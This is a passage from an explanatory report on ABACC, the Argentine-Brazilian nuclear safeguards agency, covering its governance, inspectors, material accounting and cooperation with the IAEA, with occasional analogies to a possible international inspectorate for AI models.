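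The treaty sets no voting rule for the Commission and leaves it to write its own rules. It provides for no outside member and no chairman with a casting vote, so if the members split two against two along national lines, the treaty has no way to break the tie. This prevents either country from outvoting the other, but it probably also lets each block decisions it dislikes.

The Secretariat has twelve professional officers, six from each country, and eleven support staff. The most senior Argentine and the most senior Brazilian alternate each year as Secretary and deputy. Under Article XII, the first Secretary had to come from the country that did not host the headquarters. The headquarters is in Rio de Janeiro, so the first Secretary was an Argentine, Jorge Coll. He signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA the day after the treaty took effect.

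Below them, an Argentine and a Brazilian share responsibility for each main area of work: operations, accounting, technical support, and planning and evaluation. The other two of the twelve are a finance officer and an institutional relations officer. Pairing costs more than giving each job to one person, but it makes it harder to interfere unnoticed. An Argentine officer who wanted to shorten the inspection plan for a plant at home would have to get the change past a Brazilian colleague with the same job and files.

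Immunities protect the staff from the governments they inspect. A protocol that Menem and Collor signed in August 1991 covers Commission members, Secretariat officers, inspectors and temporary advisers when they work in the other country. That country's police may not arrest them, seize their baggage or examine their papers, and its courts may not try them for what they say, write or do in their official work. They may also use codes and send documents in sealed bags. An Argentine inspector who finds a discrepancy at a Brazilian plant can therefore send her notes to the Secretariat without Brazilian officials reading them first.

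The protection belongs to the agency, not the individual. ABACC must waive it when keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. A separate agreement with Brazil covers the headquarters. Brazil brought that agreement into force in domestic law in March 1994 through *Decreto 1090*, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's congress.

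Article XVI requires the two countries to fund the agency "equitably". In practice each pays half, though the wording could have meant that Brazil paid more, since its economy is roughly three times as large. Equal payment supports the equal division of posts, because neither country can use a larger contribution to claim a greater say. Dunlap put the budget at about $5 million a year in 2022, or around $65,000 for each of the 77 nuclear facilities he counted.

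That figure understates what the inspections cost. ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so it sends samples to laboratories in the two countries, and one in Argentina may analyse uranium from Brazil. It also relies on inspectors who work mainly for other employers. The treaty contains no penalty for a government that fails to pay, and either government could cripple the agency by withholding its half of the funding.

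### Borrowed inspectors

ABACC's inspectors are engineers, technicians and safeguards specialists from the nuclear sectors of both countries. ABACC does not employ them, and they return to their ordinary jobs after each mission. Under Article XII, they answer only to the Secretariat during a mission.

Each country's nuclear commission recommends inspector candidates from its own staff and from industry, and the government proposes them to ABACC. The agency's Commission draws up a list of those it considers qualified. For every inspection, the Secretariat chooses people from the list and sends Argentines to Brazilian plants and Brazilians to Argentine ones.

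The treaty gives the inspected country no separate right to veto an inspector. The country can object through its two members of the Commission when the list of inspectors is drawn up, but whether they can block a name depends on the Commission's rules. Once an inspector has arrived, the host government can ask her to leave if it believes she is abusing her immunities, but it has to follow the procedure it would use for a foreign diplomat. This makes it awkward to expel an inspector merely for asking difficult questions.

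At the end of 2024, ABACC's list of inspectors held 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. ABACC called on only 55 of them that year, for an average of about ten inspection days each. The 28 Argentines averaged about 14 days in Brazil, where the transfer of spent fuel at Angra 2 required inspectors on site for months, while the 27 Brazilians averaged about six days in Argentina.

These numbers help to explain why the inspectors are part-time. Two or three full-time employees, each working 220 days a year, could cover the year's 543 inspector-days, but they could not be at several plants at once, and they could hardly know enrichment, reactors and fuel manufacture as well as specialists who work in those fields every day. A long list of part-time inspectors lets the Secretariat choose a centrifuge engineer for an enrichment plant and a reactor engineer for a power station. Sonia Fernández Moreno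 told Dunlap that this is an advantage over the IAEA, whose inspectors may not know a plant's technology in detail.

ABACC trains its recruits because knowing how a plant works is not the same as knowing how to inspect it. In October 2026 it held a five-day general safeguards course in Buenos Aires for ten new Argentine inspectors, which included the legal basis of their work. Experienced inspectors return for courses on particular tasks. In 2019, for example, each country held a week of training in auditing nuclear accounts and four days on cameras and seals. ABACC trained 51 inspectors in 2024, about half of those on its list. Inspectors need to know procedure well because they coordinate the joint inspections with the IAEA.

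The rule that inspectors work only in the other country makes use of the old rivalry. An Argentine engineer has no obvious reason to protect a Brazilian plant, and her government would want to know if uranium were missing from it. The rule also prevents Brazil from having its own citizens approve its uranium accounts.

The same engineer still depends on an Argentine employer for her career and on Argentine authorities for her place on the list. Someone might press her to bring home the design of a Brazilian machine that her company wants to copy. Article XIV forbids inspectors to reveal confidential information, even after they leave ABACC, but it leaves each country to punish its own citizens, wherever they commit the offence. If Argentina had encouraged an inspector to spy in Brazil, it would also be responsible for prosecuting her. Reciprocity is probably the better protection, since Brazilian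 engineers inspect Argentine plants on the same terms and each government has something to lose.

Shared professional interests could also make inspectors too lenient. Both nuclear industries benefit when ABACC reports no problems, and an inspector may be reluctant to pursue a small discrepancy because engineers from the plant she is visiting may later inspect hers. The arrangement is therefore better suited to catching one country deceiving the other than to catching both overlooking each other's faults.

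The IAEA is a check on this second danger because it inspects the same plants and draws its own conclusions. Its inspectors were sceptical of ABACC at first, and Marzo recalled that the new agency needed three years to convince them it could carry out serious technical inspections. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* attributes the agency's later credibility partly to its independence. This is ABACC's view of itself, but the IAEA's inspections give outsiders a reason to believe it.

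Using expert inspectors whose loyalties may be divided seems worth the risk for uranium, because if an inspector misreports a cylinder's weight, someone else can weigh it again. The risk would be harder to justify for AI. The people best able to test an advanced model usually work for a company that builds competing ones, and their conclusions may depend on how they chose and interpreted the tests. If a second tester reached a different result, it would be hard to show whether the first was biased or had used a different method.

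### From a discrepancy to a breach

If an Argentine inspector at Resende finds that a cylinder contains less uranium than the plant's records show, she reports the result to the Secretariat in Rio, not to her government. The Secretariat's officers evaluate the result and can look for an ordinary explanation, such as a late entry in the books or a badly calibrated scale. Under Article XIII, they must immediately tell the Commission about any discrepancy in a country's records that their evaluation reveals.

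The Commission then informs Brazil, which has to correct the problem, perhaps by amending its records or arranging a new measurement. The Commission can also ask both governments to set up a temporary group of advisers if it needs more expertise. The treaty sets no deadline for a correction, so a country could delay for a long time while appearing to cooperate.

Argentina still learns of the discrepancy, since two members of the Commission are Argentine officials. The procedure is useful because it gives both sides time to treat the matter as a technical problem. Brazil can then correct a mistake without admitting wrongdoing, and Argentina does not seem to be ignoring a threat if it waits for the correction.

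If the Commission finds that Brazil has broken its commitments, it must inform both governments. The treaty's lack of a voting rule could matter most here, because Brazil's two members might refuse to support a finding against their own country. But Argentina could act without a finding, because Article XIX allows either country to end the agreement, or suspend all or part of it, in response to a serious breach and does not require the Commission to rule first. A country that does so must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

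The treaty does not define a serious breach, and the two countries have no court or arbitrator to decide whether one has occurred. Article XVIII leaves disagreements about the treaty to diplomacy. Either country can also withdraw without alleging a breach, and the agreement then ends six months after the other country receives notice.

If Argentina suspended the agreement because it suspected Brazil of cheating, its inspectors would probably lose access to Brazilian plants just when they most needed it. The IAEA's inspections rest on a separate agreement, so Argentina would still have some information, but only what the IAEA was willing to share. The threat of suspension is therefore more useful for obtaining a correction than for dealing with a country that has already decided to cheat.

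There appears to be no public finding that either country broke the Bilateral Agreement. For 2024, ABACC concluded that it had seen no evidence of non-compliance. But the public record is a poor guide to lesser problems, because Article XIV bars the agency from disclosing confidential information about a plant without the host country's consent. Officials may have settled many small discrepancies quietly, which is how the system is meant to work. Neither country is known to have used the later stages of the dispute process, so outsiders cannot tell how well they would work.

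The treaty has no provision for dividing ABACC's equipment and records if the agreement ends. This is a minor omission for an inspectorate, because the two countries already own the uranium and can replace the cameras. An agency that held computers loaded with both sides' AI models would need such a provision, because during a six-month notice period the host state would have the other's models within reach and less and less reason to protect them. The two states would have to agree in advance who could erase the machines, and the erasure would have to happen before a withdrawal took effect.

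### Hostile presidents and tight budgets

ABACC has continued its inspections while the presidents of Argentina and Brazil were openly hostile to each other. It carried out 114 inspections in 2020, under political opponents Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Alberto Fernández of Argentina, even though the pandemic had closed borders. It carried out 112 in 2024, under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Javier Milei of Argentina, who are also political opponents.

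The clearest political strain on record came in 2018, when the governments of Mauricio Macri and Michel Temer were on fairly good terms. On 8 January Argentina removed its senior officer at the Secretariat, Sergio Solmesky, without naming a successor. *Una silla vacía desata especulaciones*, in Página/12, reported that this left Marzo, the Brazilian, in charge alone. The Commission formally appoints the senior officers, but the newspaper reported that two of Macri's closest officials would choose the successor.

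Página/12, a newspaper critical of Macri's government, reported that people in Argentina's nuclear sector wondered whether the delay was connected with US pressure. The United States wanted Argentina to sign an Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access, and Argentina and Brazil had been resisting together. The link was speculation, but the empty post matters more because an agency built on pairs can lose its balance when one government fails to fill a seat, and the treaty provides no remedy. Inspections continued, and ABACC completed its 3,000th that year. By 2024 the Secretariat had its full six officers from each country.

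Money has also been tight, particularly in Argentina, but neither government is publicly known to have withheld its contribution. In October 2026, iProfesional's *Argentina y EEUU definen las áreas de cooperación e inversión* described a plan to bring private companies into uranium mining, reactors and medical isotope sales, partly to relieve CNEA's budget. Safeguards would remain the state's responsibility. ABACC costs Argentina only about $2.5 million a year, but it also relies on the national institutions for engineers and laboratories, so the greater danger may be that those institutions lose their experienced staff.

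The two countries are also choosing different partners. Argentina discussed those investments with US officials at an IAEA conference in South Korea. In March 2026 a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, agreed to form a joint venture with a Brazilian company to look for and process critical minerals in Brazil (Infobae, *Lula hace negocios con Putin*, 2026). Neither development concerns ABACC, but together they suggest that shared resentment of foreign suppliers, which helped bring Argentina and Brazil together in the 1980s, no longer gives them the same reason to cooperate. Even so, officials from both foreign ministries and both nuclear regulators met the IAEA in Rio at ABACC's invitation on 3 November 2026.

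The agency has survived partly because a president would gain little by leaving it. The two countries' Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA is based on the common system, the SCCC, so a government that abandoned the system would save very little money and would have to reopen its arrangements with the IAEA and explain itself to the rest of the world.

ABACC also benefits from being obscure. Dunlap notes that it is largely unknown even in Argentina and Brazil, so attacking it wins few votes. An agency that held advanced American and Chinese AI models would be well known from the start and have a far larger budget. Since obscurity would not protect it, its founders might need to pay several years' funding in advance and let a deputy of the same nationality take over automatically whenever a government left a senior post empty.

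## Counting nuclear material and inspecting the other side's plants

ABACC's inspectors work from rules that neither government can change alone. The basic rules are in the annex to the Bilateral Agreement, which sets out where uranium enters the accounts, where it leaves them, and how plants must measure and record it in between. To change the annex, the two countries would have to amend the treaty. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a second, more detailed document, the General Procedures, which ABACC's Commission can update. The annex and the General Procedures together make up the SCCC. Each plant also has an Application Manual specifying the measures that apply there.

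When deciding how often to inspect a plant, ABACC considers how much nuclear material the plant holds, how quickly it processes the material, how accurately it measures the material, and how long someone would need to turn the material into part of a bomb. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the IAEA estimates that this conversion would take three to twelve months, even if all the necessary factories already exist. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, it estimates seven to ten days. A factory that makes ordinary reactor fuel therefore needs fewer visits than a store of plutonium.

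### One cycle at a fuel plant

An Argentine team inspecting Brazil's fuel plant at Resende would find uranium in several forms. According to INB (2024), the state company that runs the plant, workers convert enriched uranium hexafluoride into uranium dioxide powder, press it into pellets and build the pellets into fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count the finished assemblies, which are numbered. Powder is harder to account for because some of it sticks to machines or ends up in filters and scrap, and every weighing has a small error.

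The operator first fills in a Technical Questionnaire that describes the plant's layout, where uranium is stored, how it moves and how staff measure it. Inspectors visit to check that the plant still matches this description, and ABACC counts these visits separately from inspections. A pipe missing from the drawings could let uranium bypass the point where the operator weighs it, so even carefully kept accounts would be wrong. The description also lets inspectors divide the plant into "material balance areas", and the operator must account for everything that enters and leaves each one.

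An accounting cycle runs from one full stocktaking to the next, usually about a year later. At each stocktaking, the operator lists every container with its identity number, weight and enrichment. Brazil's nuclear authority reports the totals to ABACC, which processed 579 accounting reports from Argentina and Brazil in 2024.

The inspectors audit the books before they measure anything. They start from the stock they accepted at the last inspection and add or subtract each recorded change since then, checking it against shipping papers and weighing records. The result is the amount of uranium that should be in the plant. If the ledger shows a shipment of 40 drums and the delivery note shows 39, they have a discrepancy to resolve before they reach the storeroom.

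The inspectors then count the items and compare their identity numbers with the operator's list. Measuring every drum would take too long, so they choose some at random according to a sampling plan. They weigh these and scan them with a radiation detector. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a portable instrument can distinguish uranium enriched to 4% from natural uranium without anyone opening the drum. A detector that moves along a fuel rod can check that the rod contains pellets along its whole length. ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 such measurements in 2024.

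The inspectors also take small samples from a few containers for laboratory analysis. A count and a quick scan will usually expose a drum full of sand. Weighing and a more careful scan can reveal that someone has replaced half of a drum's uranium. If someone has taken a little from every drum, the difference may be too small for portable instruments to detect, and only precise laboratory analysis is likely to find it.

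Inspectors also test the operator's own equipment, for example by watching the staff calibrate a scale or asking them to measure a standard whose value the inspectors already know. They examine and replace the seals, and they review the camera footage for movements that don't appear in the records.

The inspectors make the first evaluation and must report which discrepancies they resolved, which remain open and whether the checks were adequate. Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, point out that this report must be especially detailed because the inspectors aren't permanent staff and may be back at their ordinary jobs by the time someone in ABACC's Rio office has a question. ABACC's permanent officers then make a second evaluation and send the conclusions to the national authority. They follow up discrepancies at once, with more urgency when the material is more sensitive or the quantity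 is larger. A discrepancy that nobody can resolve may become an anomaly, which the Secretariat reports to the Commission.

### Closing the balance

The stocktaking allows inspectors to compare the uranium that should be in the plant with the uranium they can find. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Shipments" here covers everything that properly leaves the account, including measured waste. Take an invented plant that handles uranium enriched to 4%. It begins the year with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,800 kg, so its books show 20,200 kg. The stocktaking finds 20,170 kg:

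20,000 + 5,000 − 4,800 − 20,170 = 30 kg

At 4% enrichment, those 30 kg of uranium contain 1.2 kg of uranium-235.

It is quite possible that nobody has taken anything. Suppose the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 25 kg, so about two-thirds of results would fall within 25 kg of the true figure. The apparent loss is then 1.2 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one balance in nine would show a loss at least this large when nothing was missing. The inspectors might ask the operator to reweigh some drums, but they would have no grounds for an accusation.

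An error of 25 kg is realistic for a plant of this size. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3% when a uranium fuel plant closes its balance, which would be 15 kg if applied to the year's receipts and 60 kg if applied to the opening stock.

The apparent loss of 30 kg is also small compared with what a bomb-maker would need. The IAEA sets the significant quantity for uranium enriched to less than 20% at 75 kg of contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the physicist Ed Lyman, who traces this figure to the agency's first safeguards glossary in 1980. At 4% enrichment, 1,875 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and the apparent loss is 1.6% of that 1,875 kg. If someone took the full amount, the gap would be 75 times the standard deviation, too large to explain as a weighing error.

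The annual balance is less able to reveal a theft in a larger plant. INB gives the capacity of Resende's powder line as 160 tonnes of uranium a year. If the plant ran at full capacity with an uncertainty of 0.3%, one standard deviation would be 480 kg of uranium, or about 19 kg of uranium-235 at 4% enrichment. A missing significant quantity would then be about four standard deviations, which inspectors should notice. In a plant four times as large, one standard deviation would exceed a significant quantity, and the annual balance alone could not rule out a serious theft. Inspectors would have to rely more on checking individual containers, on seals and cameras, or on more frequent balances.

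Someone might instead take a little each year and hope that it looks like error. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the MUF over several periods, because random errors partly cancel out while thefts accumulate. If someone took 30 kg a year from the invented plant, the total after nine years would be 270 kg. The combined error would be only about 75 kg if each year's errors were independent, so the loss would probably stand out. At that rate, it would take more than 60 years to collect a significant quantity. A scale that always reads slightly wrong could produce the same steady apparent loss, which is one reason inspectors test the operator's scales.

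For finished fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, because inspectors count them as whole items. Jointly held AI computers would be similar, because inspectors could count them by serial number. This kind of accounting would not work for the model weights stored on them, because copying the weights leaves the originals unchanged.

### Short-notice random inspections

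A yearly stocktaking gives the operator plenty of time to prepare. An operator who knew the date could record a false shipment or borrow drums from another site to hide a shortage during the visit. Uranium can also arrive, pass through the plant and leave between scheduled visits without an inspector seeing it.

Short-notice random inspections make it harder to falsify declarations. Usually, the operator keeps declaring what has arrived and what the plant contains without knowing when inspectors will next come. The inspectors choose a date at random, give little warning and compare the latest declaration with the material at the plant. They can't see every delivery, but the operator knows they might check any declaration.

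An invented case shows how much this adds. Suppose a plant works 250 days a year and needs 30 of them to hide a false entry. Inspectors who come only on dates announced in advance have no chance of catching it if the operator avoids those dates. If they make three visits on independently chosen random days, the chance that at least one falls within the 30 days is

1 − (220 ÷ 250)³ = 0.32

With a 32% chance each time, an operator who repeated the trick every year would have about an 85% chance of meeting an inspector within five years. A government planning a long, secret diversion would have to accept that risk.

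ABACC and the IAEA began these inspections at conversion and fuel fabrication plants in both countries in the late 2000s. Inspectors have practised the procedure at Resende and at Argentina's CONUAR fuel plant in Ezeiza, according to ABACC's *Workshop on Inspection Procedures in Manufacturing Plants* (2017). Short notice is probably harder for ABACC than for most inspectorates, because its inspectors live in the other country and have to leave their ordinary jobs to travel.

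ABACC also carried out 17 unannounced inspections in 2024, including 15 in Brazil. Another 47 inspections that year were short-notice visits or scheduled checks between stocktakings, and 48 were full checks of a plant's annual inventory.

### Laboratories in both countries

The samples go to laboratories that belong to the two countries. ABACC's *Partners Laboratories* lists three at Argentina's nuclear commission, CNEA, and two in Brazil, one run by the nuclear commission, CNEN, and one by the navy's technology centre in São Paulo. Dunlap attributes this arrangement partly to ABACC's small budget and traces it to the technical cooperation of the 1980s. ABACC collected only 45 samples in 2025, fewer than one a week, so a laboratory of its own would often have stood idle.

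Sending a sample across the border also makes the result easier for the other country to trust. If a Brazilian laboratory analysed uranium from a Brazilian plant, Argentina might wonder whether someone had adjusted the result. An Argentine laboratory has no reason to help the plant. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants for the same reason. However, Dunlap says only that samples "might be" analysed in the other country, so this may not be a fixed rule.

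The arrangement works only if a laboratory in Buenos Aires and one in São Paulo get the same result from the same uranium. The laboratories check this by analysing identical samples and comparing their results, and ABACC (2017) describes a two-day meeting on one such exercise. The IAEA organises similar comparisons, and the US Department of Energy has sent samples to the South American laboratories for testing. If a laboratory's results are consistently too high, the error shows up in these exercises before it can cause a dispute about a real plant.

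Tests of this kind also helped the laboratories learn to analyse swipe samples, a more delicate technique. *Development of Low Level Environmental Sampling Capabilities for Uranium* (Guidicini, Hembree and colleagues, 2002) describes how ABACC and the US Department of Energy assessed the laboratories' ability to do this from June 1998. Staff were trained in South America and the United States, and the laboratories analysed standard swipes that the IAEA had prepared. ABACC now uses the technique regularly and took 56 environmental samples in 2024.

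ABACC has also changed how it samples uranium hexafluoride at enrichment plants. Inspectors can now capture the uranium on alumina pellets instead of collecting the gas in a container, and the pellets are easier to transport than a reactive gas. The IAEA and laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, the United States and Europe tested this "ABACC-Cristallini" method, and the standards body ASTM International certified it. ABACC first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, when the IAEA was still considering whether to approve it for its own routine use.

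### Inspections in numbers

The number of plants ABACC inspects is fairly stable, but the time it spends inspecting them varies much more. The table uses Dunlap's figures for 2020, ABACC's reports for 2021 and 2024, and its headline figures for 2025.

| Year | Facilities | Inspections | Design visits | Inspector-days, including travel and preparation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 77 | 114 | 70 | 889 |
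| 2021 | 75 | 107 | 62 | 1,136 |
| 2024 | 75 | 112 | 61 | 1,222 |
| 2025 | 75 | 119 | not given | not given |

ABACC reports two counts of inspector-days. For 2024, it gives 543 days of "inspection effort" and 1,222 days of "availability". Availability is the broader measure and includes travel and the work before and after each inspection. Gonzalez and colleagues describe their figure of 874 days for 2023 this way, and the increase from 874 to 1,222 matches the 40% rise in availability that ABACC reports between 2023 and 2024. ABACC's *Annual Report 2021* describes its figure of 1,136 days in similar terms. Dunlap gives 889 days for 2020 without defining them, but that figure fits the availability series much better than the narrower one. If it does measure availability, ABACC's work increased by more than a third between 2020 and 2024, and comparing the 889 with the 543 would wrongly suggest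 a fall of more than a third.

ABACC's inspection figures for 2020 look much like those of an ordinary year, despite the pandemic. ABACC says it completed its whole inspection plan, and the total of 889 inspector-days was slightly higher than in 2023. Inspectors made only 650 radiation measurements in 2020, compared with 1,581 in 2024, but the pandemic is probably not the main reason, since they made only 741 in 2023. The number of measurements was high in 2021 and 2024, when the operator at Angra 2 was moving spent fuel into dry storage. These transfers also took up a large share of the inspectors' time in those years.

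Most facilities on ABACC's list need little attention. Half of the 75 in 2024 were laboratories, storage sites and other small sites, most of them in Argentina. Argentina had twice as many facilities as Brazil, but Brazil accounted for 387 of the year's 543 days of inspection effort. The average of one or two inspections per facility is therefore a poor measure of how closely ABACC watches an enrichment plant or a power station.

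The totals also can't show whether the inspectors would have detected cheating. ABACC could complete every planned visit and still miss it if the plan covered the wrong places.

### What inspectors would catch and what they would miss

The system works best at detecting the removal of a large amount of declared material. Suppose the invented fuel plant keeps its stock in 200 drums of about 100 kg each. To obtain a significant quantity, a thief would have to empty about 19 of them. If the thief refilled those drums with something else and inspectors scanned 30 drums at random, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false drum. They wouldn't need to know which drums were suspicious, as long as the thief couldn't predict their choice.

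The IAEA lists other ways to hide a theft. Most have a matching check, and a cheat would have to defeat several of these checks at once. An operator can falsify the books, but the entries must still match the shipping papers and the recipient's records. An operator can also borrow drums from another plant to fill a gap, but inspectors can seal the containers at one site before visiting the next, or arrive at short notice. If an operator tampers with a seal or blocks access to a room, inspectors may not learn what happened to the uranium, but they will usually know that something is wrong.

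Small losses are much harder to detect, because a theft of a few kilograms looks like ordinary error. This matters less for uranium fuel enriched to 4%, since a thief would need nearly two tonnes of it, than it would for plutonium, of which 8 kg is a significant quantity. Detection can also be slow. Uranium that disappears the day after a stocktaking may not show up in the annual balance for almost a year, and the IAEA's upper estimate for turning it into bomb components is about as long. The checks between stocktakings are meant to shorten that delay.

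The most serious weakness of ABACC's inspections is that they can miss undeclared sites. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the inspections as verifying the inventories and activities that Argentina and Brazil have declared. The treaty covers all nuclear material in both countries, but inspectors have no questionnaire, books or cameras to check for a secret plant. Inspectors who visited only declared plants would not have found Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu while it was secret.

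Even if inspectors never find a secret plant, accounting still makes it harder to run, because the plant needs uranium. Taking uranium from a declared site would leave a gap in that site's balance. To avoid this, the government would need an undeclared source, such as a hidden mine, and perhaps a second secret plant to convert the ore. The IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so the government would have to hide a considerable supply operation as well as the original plant.

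Swipe samples can also help, because dust inside a declared plant may contain particles of uranium enriched beyond what the operator has reported, or particles that came from somewhere else. But inspectors can collect dust only from places they can enter. To find an undeclared site, Argentina and Brazil would probably still depend on intelligence or press reports, as they did in the 1980s.

An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if it tested only the models that each state declared. A government could submit a modest model and keep a stronger one elsewhere. The hidden model would need many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors might look for those.

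For nuclear material, the IAEA has a stronger tool, the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access. Argentina and Brazil were still resisting the protocol in 2018. The IAEA will conclude that *all* nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if the country has an Additional Protocol in force and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Without a protocol, the IAEA's annual conclusion covers only the material the country has declared.

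## Sharing equipment and findings with the IAEA

The IAEA bases its annual conclusion on its own inspections in Argentina and Brazil, but its inspectors check accounts that come through ABACC. The Quadripartite Agreement divides the work between the two agencies. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed it in Vienna on 13 December 1991, and it took effect on 4 March 1994. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) reproduces the text, including a Protocol on how the agencies cooperate.

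The agreement requires ABACC and the IAEA to avoid unnecessary duplication, but each must reach its own conclusions. These rules conflict to some extent, because the surest way for the IAEA to be independent would be to repeat everything ABACC does.

### How the two agencies divide the work

ABACC keeps the central accounts of nuclear material for both countries. Every month it reports changes in each plant's stock to the IAEA, and after a stocktaking it reports the full inventory and the amount of material unaccounted for. The IAEA enters these figures in its own books and returns a statement every six months showing how much each plant should hold. If a report is lost or someone enters a figure wrongly, the two sets of books will not match.

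ABACC must tell the IAEA promptly, without waiting for the monthly report, if it believes a plant may have lost more material than an agreed limit. It must do the same if an unexpected change at a plant has made it possible for someone to remove material without authorisation.

ABACC also gives the IAEA its reports on every inspection it carries out under the agreement, while the IAEA has to give ABACC only its own results and conclusions. The exchange is unequal because the IAEA must check ABACC's findings as well as the plants.

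The agreement limits how much routine inspection the IAEA can do at each plant. If a fuel plant handles uranium enriched to no more than 5%, the limit is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to at least 1%, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Running at full capacity on uranium enriched to 4%, the powder line at Resende would have a limit of about 202 days:

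160,000 kg × 0.04² = 256 effective kilograms

100 + (0.4 × 256) = 202 inspector-days

That is more than a third of the time ABACC spent inspecting all the plants in both countries in 2024. In practice the IAEA should need far less time, because the Protocol requires it to take ABACC's inspections into account, and the two agencies and the host state agree in advance how much inspection each plant needs and what each agency will do there.

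The agreed amount of inspection applies only while ABACC sends its reports and does its share of the inspections. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has fallen short, a Liaison Committee representing all four parties, or its sub-committee, must meet as soon as possible. The committee can then propose a different amount. ABACC's *Annual Report* (2017) describes the Liaison Committee as the highest decision-making authority under the agreement. The Protocol requires it to meet at least once a year, but by ABACC's count the 2024 meeting was only the 22nd in three decades.

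ABACC and IAEA inspectors often visit a plant together. They choose containers at random by an agreed method and take samples for both agencies from the same ones. Each agency has its own samples analysed. If a laboratory in São Paulo altered ABACC's result, the IAEA's sample from the same container could expose it. Joint sampling gives a better check on the laboratories but doesn't cover more of the plant, because a second sample from one container can't reveal a problem in another that nobody opened. The IAEA can ask for additional samples if it pays for them.

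The IAEA also has the right to make independent measurements, check the calibration of instruments and watch the operator's staff take samples. It needs these rights because it reports to governments that have no seat in ABACC. If it merely endorsed ABACC's results, those governments would have only the conclusions of an agency owned by the two countries it inspects.

Neither agency's inspectors run the plants. The agreement bars IAEA inspectors from operating a facility or directing its staff, so an inspector who wants a valve closed or a drum moved must ask the operator to do it. ABACC and the host state may send people to accompany IAEA inspectors, as long as the escorts don't delay the inspectors.

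### Winning the IAEA's confidence

The IAEA had reasonable doubts about ABACC at first, and by Marco Marzo's account they took about three years to overcome. ABACC was new and small, and it borrowed its inspectors from the industries it inspected. The two governments that owned it had spent years refusing to put all their plants under international inspection.

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA must consider how effective ABACC's safeguards are when it decides how often to inspect a plant. It looks at whether the safeguards are independent of plant operators, how promptly ABACC sends its reports, and whether ABACC's figures agree with the IAEA's own measurements. A poor record could lead to more IAEA inspections of Argentine and Brazilian plants, so both governments had a reason to make ABACC competent even if they cared little about what the IAEA thought of it.

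The two agencies' first large task under the agreement was to verify the initial inventory of all nuclear material in both countries, which made 1994 unusually busy. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports that cooperation improved significantly once the agencies approved guidelines for coordinating their inspections. The agencies revise these guidelines as ABACC's capabilities and independence develop, and most of the shared use of equipment depends on them. Marzo and his co-authors all worked for ABACC, so their history may understate friction between the agencies, but it suggests that ABACC had to prove itself as an inspectorate before the IAEA would rely on its instruments.

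### Relying on the same instruments

By 2021 ABACC and the IAEA had agreed on about forty procedures for using equipment jointly, according to Marzo and colleagues. They also plan purchases together. Peixoto (2010), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, lists sharing the cost of cameras and other specialised equipment among the ways they cooperate, and says the cooperation is meant to reduce both the staff required and the intrusion into plants. An operator would rather make room for one camera over a fuel pond than for two, each with its own cables and maintenance crew.

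ABACC had 47 of its own cameras in use in 2024, up from 34 in 2020. It also carried out 17 technical missions in 2024 to install or maintain cameras and other equipment.

If ABACC owns and maintains a camera, the IAEA needs a way to trust its pictures. *Safeguards in Latin American Countries* (Peixoto 2008) names data authentication as the way to keep the two agencies' conclusions independent. A modern safeguards camera digitally signs each picture with a secret key stored inside its sealed case. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the picture came from that camera and hasn't been changed since, but can't use that key to forge a signature. Each agency can therefore keep its own copy of the recording and check it without relying on the other.

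ABACC and the IAEA both need to examine a shared camera before they rely on it, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the camera was pointing at the right place or that nobody had tampered with it before it began recording. ABACC reports that the two agencies have begun to certify shared cameras together remotely, so specialists don't always have to travel to the plant.

Seals protect the equipment after installation. The agreement allows the IAEA to use its own seals where the parties have agreed to them, and ABACC also has its own. If each agency seals the same camera cabinet, neither can open it without breaking the other's seal. An ABACC technician who needs to replace a battery would have to arrange the visit with the IAEA or explain the broken seal afterwards. The detailed procedures don't appear to be public, so it is unclear how often the agencies use double seals or which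 collects the recordings first.

Faults are a more common problem than sabotage. Some shared equipment sends regular signals to ABACC's headquarters in Rio showing whether it is working. If a camera loses power, a technician may be able to fix it before the gap in the recording becomes serious. Without the signal, inspectors might not learn until their next visit that the camera had stopped weeks earlier. They would then have to either find other evidence that nothing had moved, such as an intact seal or footage from a second camera, or measure the material again.

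When ABACC and the IAEA share equipment, one failure can leave both without data. Two separate cameras would be less likely to fail on the same day, and someone who wanted to deceive both agencies would have to tamper with both cameras. Joint use therefore saves money but gives up some protection. The IAEA can limit the risk by checking the equipment's calibration or asking to install its own, but it loses part of the saving each time.

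### Atucha, Angra and the audit program

The Atucha and Angra power stations need different kinds of surveillance. Angra's reactors have to shut down for refuelling, so inspectors know when fuel will move and can seal the reactor between shutdowns. The operator of Atucha I can replace fuel while the reactor is running, so used fuel may come out on almost any day. Inspectors would have to stay at the plant full-time to watch every movement, so they rely on equipment that runs unattended.

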